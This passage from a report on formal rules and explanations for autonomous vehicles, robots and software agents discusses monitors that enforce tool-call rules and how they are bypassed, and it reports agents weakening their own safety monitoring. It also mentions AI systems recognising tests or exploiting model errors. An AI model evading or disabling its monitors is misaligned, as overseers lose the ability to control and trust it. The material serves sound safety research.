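| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | Satisfaction, trust, self-rated understanding | Liking, trust |
| *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* | Trust, confidence, users' picture of the robot | Trust, possibly predicting |

People can feel that they understand a system and still be wrong about what it will do, so self-rated understanding does not show that they can predict its behavior. The biggest gap in the research is the lack of an experiment in which operators read a plausible explanation of a faulty decision and researchers count how many find the fault. JPL's trial with six participants involved a simulated fault, but the researchers did not report how often people found the cause.

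### Four ways a correct explanation can mislead

Suppose an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline turns back before the last section. A program compares the log with the rules and reports: "Continuing would have broken rule 3. The battery was at 35 percent, the last section and the trip home would have used 25, and the vehicle must return with at least 20."

The arithmetic is correct, since the vehicle would have returned with only 10 percent. But any of the following could also be true.

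| What the operator does not know | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge was faulty, and the charge was really 60 percent | Calculate the charge from the power used | The vehicle has used 800 of 2,000 watt-hours, so 60 percent is left |
| The 20 percent reserve was meant only for dives under ice | Show operators runs that only just obey the rule | The vehicle skips a section although a boat is waiting to collect it |
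| The vehicle turned back because its time limit had expired | Rerun the decision with a full battery | It still turns back |
| The support ship recalled the vehicle, but the log omits the message | Rerun the decision with the logged inputs | It carries on |

In the first case, the vehicle acted on a false belief. The explanation reports that belief accurately, and the operator might charge the battery for longer next time instead of replacing the gauge. The independent calculation helps only if it does not use data from the faulty sensor.

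In the second case, the vehicle worked correctly, but the rule required a needlessly large reserve. Checks on the specification, such as whether the rules can all hold at once, would not reveal this, because such a reserve need not conflict with any other rule. Operators could notice the problem in an example run before the mission, or by asking afterwards where the 20 percent figure came from.

In the last two cases, the vehicle turned back between waypoints, but its software tests rule 3 only at waypoints. The program reported only that continuing would have broken a rule, not that the low charge caused the decision. But an operator who asked "why?" will probably read the answer as a cause. If the time limit was the real reason, a bigger battery would not get the last section inspected.

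The rerun with a full battery shows that something other than low charge was enough to turn the vehicle back, but low charge might also have been enough by itself. Engineers could then extend the time limit while leaving the charge at 35 percent. If the vehicle carried on, the time limit was the reason it had turned back.

A rerun that gives a different result from the original run can show that the log is incomplete, but not what is missing. The rerun also has to start from the original sensor readings. If the thermostat with one faulty reading had logged only the average temperature, a rerun would turn the heating on again and engineers would find nothing wrong.

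### Are formulas only for machines and experts?

Supporters of formal methods can reply that operators don't need to read formulas, because experts write them, machines check them, and a program can translate them into plain language for everyone else.

A model checker does not need a readable formula, and it could probably have solved the grid games without human help, because winning had an exact definition. The researchers chose such games so that they could mark the answers. Operators' goals for a real mission are often harder to define, so a person still has to judge whether the rules express them.

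The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy slightly in the first STL experiment and made no significant difference in the second, but both experiments included few experts. Siu and colleagues also cite a study in which students taking a course on Z, another specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89 percent of the time but incomplete operations only 63 percent. In other research on Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that experts rarely practise checking specifications by hand, so training aimed at finding flaws might help.

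Plain-language translations can also mislead. Luckcuck and colleagues propose translating verified properties into natural language so that people without a formal background can check the properties against the requirements. Siu and colleagues tested a very similar text format, and it did not make people more accurate. This may be because English encourages everyday habits of reasoning. For example, "The rover stops if the battery is low" can suggest that the rover stops only then, whereas the formula allows it to stop at any time. Hurley and colleagues left out English translations because earlier research had found that readers replaced logic with such habits.

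However, the text in the first experiment was a literal translation of a whole specification. A program's explanation of one decision can be much shorter, such as "The charge was 39 percent, and the rover may not drive below 40." The underwater study suggests that specialists find short answers helpful, though it relied on their own ratings. The case for using plain text is therefore stronger for explaining a single decision than for judging whether a rule is right.

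Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help people judge rules by automatically showing them edge cases, in which a system obeys the rules but violates what people want. A program could use STL's margins to generate a varied set of runs that only just pass. For the capture-the-flag specification, it might show the robot reaching the flag at the last step, far from home, and people could see that the robot has not won without knowing logic. Hurley and colleagues have not tested the idea. People could also see only a few of the possible runs, so they might still miss a flaw that appears in the others.

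## Which of these methods carry over to systems on Earth?

An example run can expose a bad rule only if the simulator that produced it resembles the real world. Spacecraft engineers often have such a simulator, along with other advantages that the methods in earlier sections depend on:

- **Known actions.** Crosscheck can test every constraint on an activity because planners defined the activity beforehand.
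- **Measurable resources.** A rule can set a limit on battery charge because the rover measures it.
- **Well-modelled physics.** A program can work out what would have happened if the rover had driven on.
- **Trained operators.** They know which questions to ask and what the answers mean.
- **Time to review.** The Mars team can study one day's decisions before it plans the next.

None of these conditions holds perfectly on Mars, where soft soil has surprised the rover's drivers. The table gives a rough judgement of how well four kinds of system on Earth meet them.

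| Condition | Underwater and offshore vehicles | Nuclear inspection robots | Road vehicles | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since one tool may run any command |
| Measurable resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: cost and time, but rarely harm |
| Well-modelled physics | Partly, because of currents and wind | Mostly, in a mapped building | For the car, but not for other people | Not applicable, and users are unpredictable |
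| Trained operators | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Time to review | Yes | Yes | After a trip, but there are too many to study | Often, but there are too many runs to study |

### Under water and offshore

Underwater vehicles are the closest relatives of spacecraft. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a vehicle has to deal with most problems alone.

Battery rules carry over almost unchanged. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) describes a vehicle whose engineers used a model checker to check this rule, slightly simplified here:

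G(battery_low → station_keeping)

The vehicle must hold its position whenever the battery is too low to continue the mission. An operator who wants to know why it stopped following the pipe can find a clear answer in the rule and the log. But holding position against a current takes energy, so a vehicle could obey this rule until its battery was flat. Engineers need another rule to make it surface in time.

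Britain's National Oceanography Centre has a vehicle that surveys corrosion protection and takes core samples. Its safety program, the Last Response Engine, sits between the operator and the autopilot. Researchers first modelled the vehicle and verified it with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Later, in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), language models generated the system models and verification files for the same vehicle, but people still wrote the requirements.

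The sea is harder to model than the vehicle. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) treats currents as a disturbance within an assumed range. Its method searches for a way of steering that satisfies an STL formula however the current varies within that range.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 1 metre per second through the water and must cover the 1,800 metres back to its ship within an hour. The worst case is a current flowing straight against it.

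| Strongest current assumed | Slowest progress | Longest return trip | Can engineers prove that it returns in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 43 minutes | Yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 60 minutes | Yes, just |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 150 minutes | **No** |

If the engineers assume 0.3 and the real current is 0.6, the trip takes 75 minutes and the vehicle is late, even though the proof is correct. If they assume 0.8 to be safe, they can't approve the mission. The paper warns of both errors and calculates the largest disturbance that a plan can withstand, which would be 0.5 in this example. That number would be useful in an explanation, because an operator can compare it with the current the vehicle measured.

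The vehicle also has to interpret what it senses. Farrell and colleagues describe a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a low-cost vehicle uses neural networks to interpret its sonar as it follows pipes or cables. The project team has verified the networks and some aspects of the complete control loop. Environmental uncertainty and the vehicle's incomplete view of its surroundings remain open problems.

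Offshore drones usually have a better link to their operators. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) draws on experience from three British research hubs for nuclear, offshore and space robots. In one of its examples, an operator selects points of interest on an oil platform, and the drone plans its own route while sending live images. The operator can intervene, so oversight is limited only when the link fails or something happens too quickly for the operator to react, such as a gust near the structure. A BDI agent's log or a monitor's record would still help explain the drone's decisions afterwards, but the operator often won't need an explanation to prevent a mistake.

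### Inside nuclear sites

Nuclear inspection robots meet more of the conditions than any other system in the table. They often work in mapped buildings with few people and well-known hazards.

The explainable rover for a nuclear waste store was only a design, but Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built and tested a robot for similar inspections. Ordinary navigation software drives a small four-wheeled robot, and an independent safety system can stop it. The safety system enforces one rule, which is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

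The team wrote the rule in FRET, implemented it as a Gwendolen agent and checked the agent with AJPF. They used Dafny to verify the agent's integration with the navigation software, then tested the robot in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory. An investigator could therefore follow the rule from the original sentence to the program that enforces it. The logging that Koeman and colleagues added to Gwendolen could also provide a faithful reason for every stop the agent ordered.

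The proof covers the order to stop but not the robot's braking distance. If the sensor reported ten times a second, a robot moving at half a metre per second would cover all 5 centimetres between two reports. Benjumea and colleagues exclude sensor processing and the messages between programs from their proofs, and recommend the design for structured settings with well-defined hazards.

Even in such settings, a rule can work against its purpose. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that measures radiation at four waypoints. When its safety controller enters Caution mode, the robot continues along its route at reduced speed, which, according to the paper, limits its radiation exposure. But at a constant dose rate, a robot that crosses an area at half speed receives twice the dose. A model checker could prove that the robot always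 slows down in Caution mode, and an explanation could accurately report the rule, without either revealing this problem.

### On the road

A car has few controls and its physics is well understood, but traffic rules were written for human drivers. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), researchers have manually translated selected rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and German traffic law, including those for intersections, motorways, safe distances and overtaking. They often use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL.

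*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) includes Rizaldi and colleagues' *Formalising and monitoring traffic rules for autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* in its list of projects. The researchers first wrote traffic rules in abstract form, then defined vague terms such as "safe distance" using positions, speeds and accelerations. They used Isabelle to prove these definitions sound and generated a monitor from them.

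A common definition of safe distance is the gap a car needs to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

safe distance = v × r + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed, r its reaction time and b its braking power, while u and c are the speed and braking power of the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the gap is 20 metres.

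| Reaction time | Following car's braking | Safe distance | Is 20 metres enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 8 m/s² | 9 metres | Yes |
| 0.3 seconds | 6 m/s² | 28 metres | **No** |
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 30 metres | **No** |

A car's software might report that the gap was 20 metres and the minimum was 9. After a crash on worn tyres, an investigator would need to know that the 9-metre minimum assumed good tyres. The car therefore has to record the assumptions behind a limit as well as the limit itself.

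Other rules are difficult to formalize. German law also forbids a driver to brake hard without a compelling reason. A child in the road is clearly a compelling reason, but an object that might be a plastic bag or a small animal is harder to classify. Engineers can write a list of acceptable reasons, but a court may later disagree with it.

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the car may have to cross a solid line or wait indefinitely. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles such cases by ranking the rules by importance, as in the example of the robot that went shopping with too little money. The ranking gives a faithful reason for crossing the line, but the public and lawmakers have to decide whether the ranking is right.

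Other road users also weaken contrastive explanations. If a passenger asks why the car braked instead of driving on, a program can calculate where the car would have been two seconds later, but not whether the pedestrian at the kerb would have stepped out.

### Software agents

Unlike a spacecraft, a software agent can produce a complete trace, because its tool calls are already data. This makes it well suited to checks on procedure. For example, an agent might give the same answer whether or not it looked up the documents it was supposed to use, and a test of the answer alone would miss the difference. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks the order and content of tool calls. It uses one specification language both to assess finished runs and to enforce rules during a run, so an explanation can cite the same rule that blocked a call.

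*VIGIL* (2026) makes each enforcement decision by asking a solver whether the trace is consistent with a policy. Because a recorded trace is finite, the software can unfold a temporal rule into an ordinary formula. Suppose an agent may delete a database only after backing it up, and it tries to delete one at step 3. The rule becomes:

delete at step 3 → (backup at step 1 ∨ backup at step 2)

If the trace shows no backup at either step, the deletion conflicts with the rule. Those three facts and the rule form a minimal conflict set that could serve as an explanation.

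*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that if a trace has obeyed its specification so far, any tool call the software returns will keep it that way. If the language model can't produce a permitted call after a set number of attempts, the software returns an error message that has no other effect. Repeating the argument at each step shows that the agent never breaks the specification, however long it runs.

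The guarantee covers only what the trace records. If the backup tool reports success but writes an empty file, the agent can delete the database without breaking a rule that requires a backup first. A rule about a tool called "delete" also offers no protection if the agent can delete the same data with a general-purpose command line.

Agents may also interfere with the monitor. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents weakened their own safety monitoring, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it and by recording every attempt to change the monitor's settings. The record could show the instruction that preceded an attempt and the permission that allowed it, but not why the model made the attempt.

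### What changes on Earth

Bandwidth is usually much less of a problem on Earth than in space, except under water. Engineers can often keep every input to a decision and rerun it exactly, whereas operators of a Neptune probe would have to infer some of the inputs. The limit on Earth is how much people can review, and monitors can help by selecting the few decisions that broke a rule or came close. Full recordings also raise a privacy problem that doesn't arise on Mars, because a car's cameras film people who never agreed to it.

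Many systems on Earth can enter a safe state when something goes wrong. A nuclear robot can halt until somebody fetches it, and a drone described by Farrell and colleagues retraces its path out of a mine and lands if it loses its signal. A software agent can often simply do nothing. These fallbacks make simple, provable rules much more useful. Stopping is a less reliable fallback for a car on a motorway, because stopping in a live lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

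The people who ask for explanations are different too. A rover's operators helped write its rules and want to improve the next plan, whereas a cyclist who asks why a car passed so close had no say in the rules and can't see the log. The car's software might report, "The gap was 1.6 metres and the minimum is 1.5." This may be faithful, but it doesn't address the objection if the cyclist thinks 1.5 metres is too little. An adequate answer would also say who chose the limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. None of that is in the trace, so the company has to supply it.

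### What standards and law ask for

IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard published in 2021, comes closest to requiring the explanations described here. The standard sets five levels of transparency for each stakeholder group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The draft described in *IEEE P7001* requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

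A formal explanation could meet all three conditions, but it could also fail the second even if every statement in it is true. For example, the underwater vehicle's battery report would fail that condition if the vehicle actually turned back because of the time limit.

The draft's requirements differ by group. Users should be able to ask a robot why it did something and, at a higher level, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A BDI agent can answer the first question from its log and the second with a dry run. Certifiers need evidence of how the developers verified the system, such as a proof and the materials to reproduce it. Accident investigators need a recording of events and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.

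Britain's nuclear regulator puts less weight on explaining individual decisions. In its 2024 paper on AI regulation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the level of explainability required depends on the safety claim. If conventional equipment already controls the risk, the site operator mainly has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. If the AI performs a critical safety function, ONR expects much more. As of April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain used AI for such a function.

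ONR staff also contributed to the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021). Its seven recommendations include making decisions transparent and verifiable, tracing requirements into the finished system, and placing an analysable "governor" between a learned component and the rest of the robot. Safe-ROS fits these recommendations well. ONR would probably give more weight to its proof than to its explanations, because the proof helps to show that a navigation error can't lead to a collision.

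The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators take a similar view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor official guidance. They single out systems whose failure would be serious and whose output people can't check in a reasonable time. For these, the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage. They also say there is no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so safety may have to come from the design around it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, adds that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. Without one, a proof or explanation can't be based on a specified rule.

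The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements, but most of the relevant ones don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and delayed the rules without fixing the Act.

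The table shows three of the Act's provisions.

| Provision | What it asks for | Would a formal explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | The system automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | No, but the trace behind the explanation could be |
| Article 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and intervene or stop it, in proportion to the risk | No, although it could help people interpret the output |
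| Article 86, explanation | People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | Possibly, if it is clear and covers the whole decision |

Article 14 is the hardest for systems with limited oversight to satisfy, because even a perfect explanation after the event does not let anyone intervene in time. A developer would have to argue that limits set in advance, a monitor and an automatic safe stop are proportionate to the risk. The Act's emphasis on people who can step in suggests that this argument will be easier to make for a robot that can halt than for one that can't.

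Article 86 covers decisions based on systems in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and lending, but excludes critical infrastructure, so it matters more for software agents than for inspection robots. Suppose an agent rejects a loan application. It could tell the applicant, "Your income was €200 a month below the limit, and you met every other condition." That might explain the decision, provided that the limit decided the outcome, whereas saying that the agent obeyed all 40 of its rules would not.

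Cars largely fall outside these provisions. The Act leaves them to vehicle approval law, which must take its high-risk requirements into account in future.

### Could formal guarantees cover much more?

Some researchers want guarantees for far more capable AI systems than these. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

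- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

If a single failure could be catastrophic, safe behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a system that might recognise a test. A proof of safety covers situations that nobody thought to test, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. A neural network could propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof.

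The world model can allow for a range of possibilities, as with the underwater currents, or give an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't have to predict everything. People can also inspect its assumptions, which they can't easily do with a neural network. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Safe-ROS and the enforcement of rules on tool calls show that small versions of them already work.

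The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough in the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) stresses that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions hold for the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. To prove that an AI system's biological designs can't hurt anyone, for example, engineers would need a reliable model of how new molecules affect the human body.

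A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the highest probability of harm that a proof allows within the model, and q the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

probability of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1 percent, the total could be as high as 1.0001 percent. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change the total. This is a worst case, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a capable AI system searches for plans that score well in the model, and some plans may score well because the model is wrong about them. The search could therefore lead the system towards the model's mistakes.

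Engineers can make the model more cautious, but then they face the same problem as with the currents. If the model allows for every way people might react to an AI system's advice, the system may be unable to prove that any advice is safe.

Supporters can reply that a monitor should check the model's assumptions while the system runs and stop the system when one fails. This works well for the robot in the waste store, which can measure its distance to an obstacle and stop with little harm. It works less well if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone can measure it.

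AI systems have recently become very good at writing proofs, which is one part of this programme. In November 2026, for example, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* reports that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. The difficulty of writing proofs by hand is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss guaranteed safe AI. AI-written proofs also help with search and expertise, two of Chien's four obstacles for space missions.

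Proofs that take less effort can also help indirectly. Engineers could verify a system again after every software update, or test whether a guarantee holds under a hundred different models of the sea. If it fails under three of them, they know which assumptions to investigate. This can reduce q in the formula above, but only if at least some of the models capture what the original one got wrong.

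Formal proofs should help most where the environment is itself software. A file system can be described exactly, so a proof that an agent can't read a protected folder could hold for the real computer, as long as the hardware works and the description matches the installed code. If the agent may also send emails, a proof can show that they go only to permitted recipients, but not what those recipients will do after reading them.

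In mathematics, the statement to be proved is complete, and its truth doesn't depend on physical conditions or how people behave. A proof that a car drives safely also needs measurements, such as the friction of the road, and decisions, such as how close the car may pass to a cyclist, which a better theorem prover can't provide.
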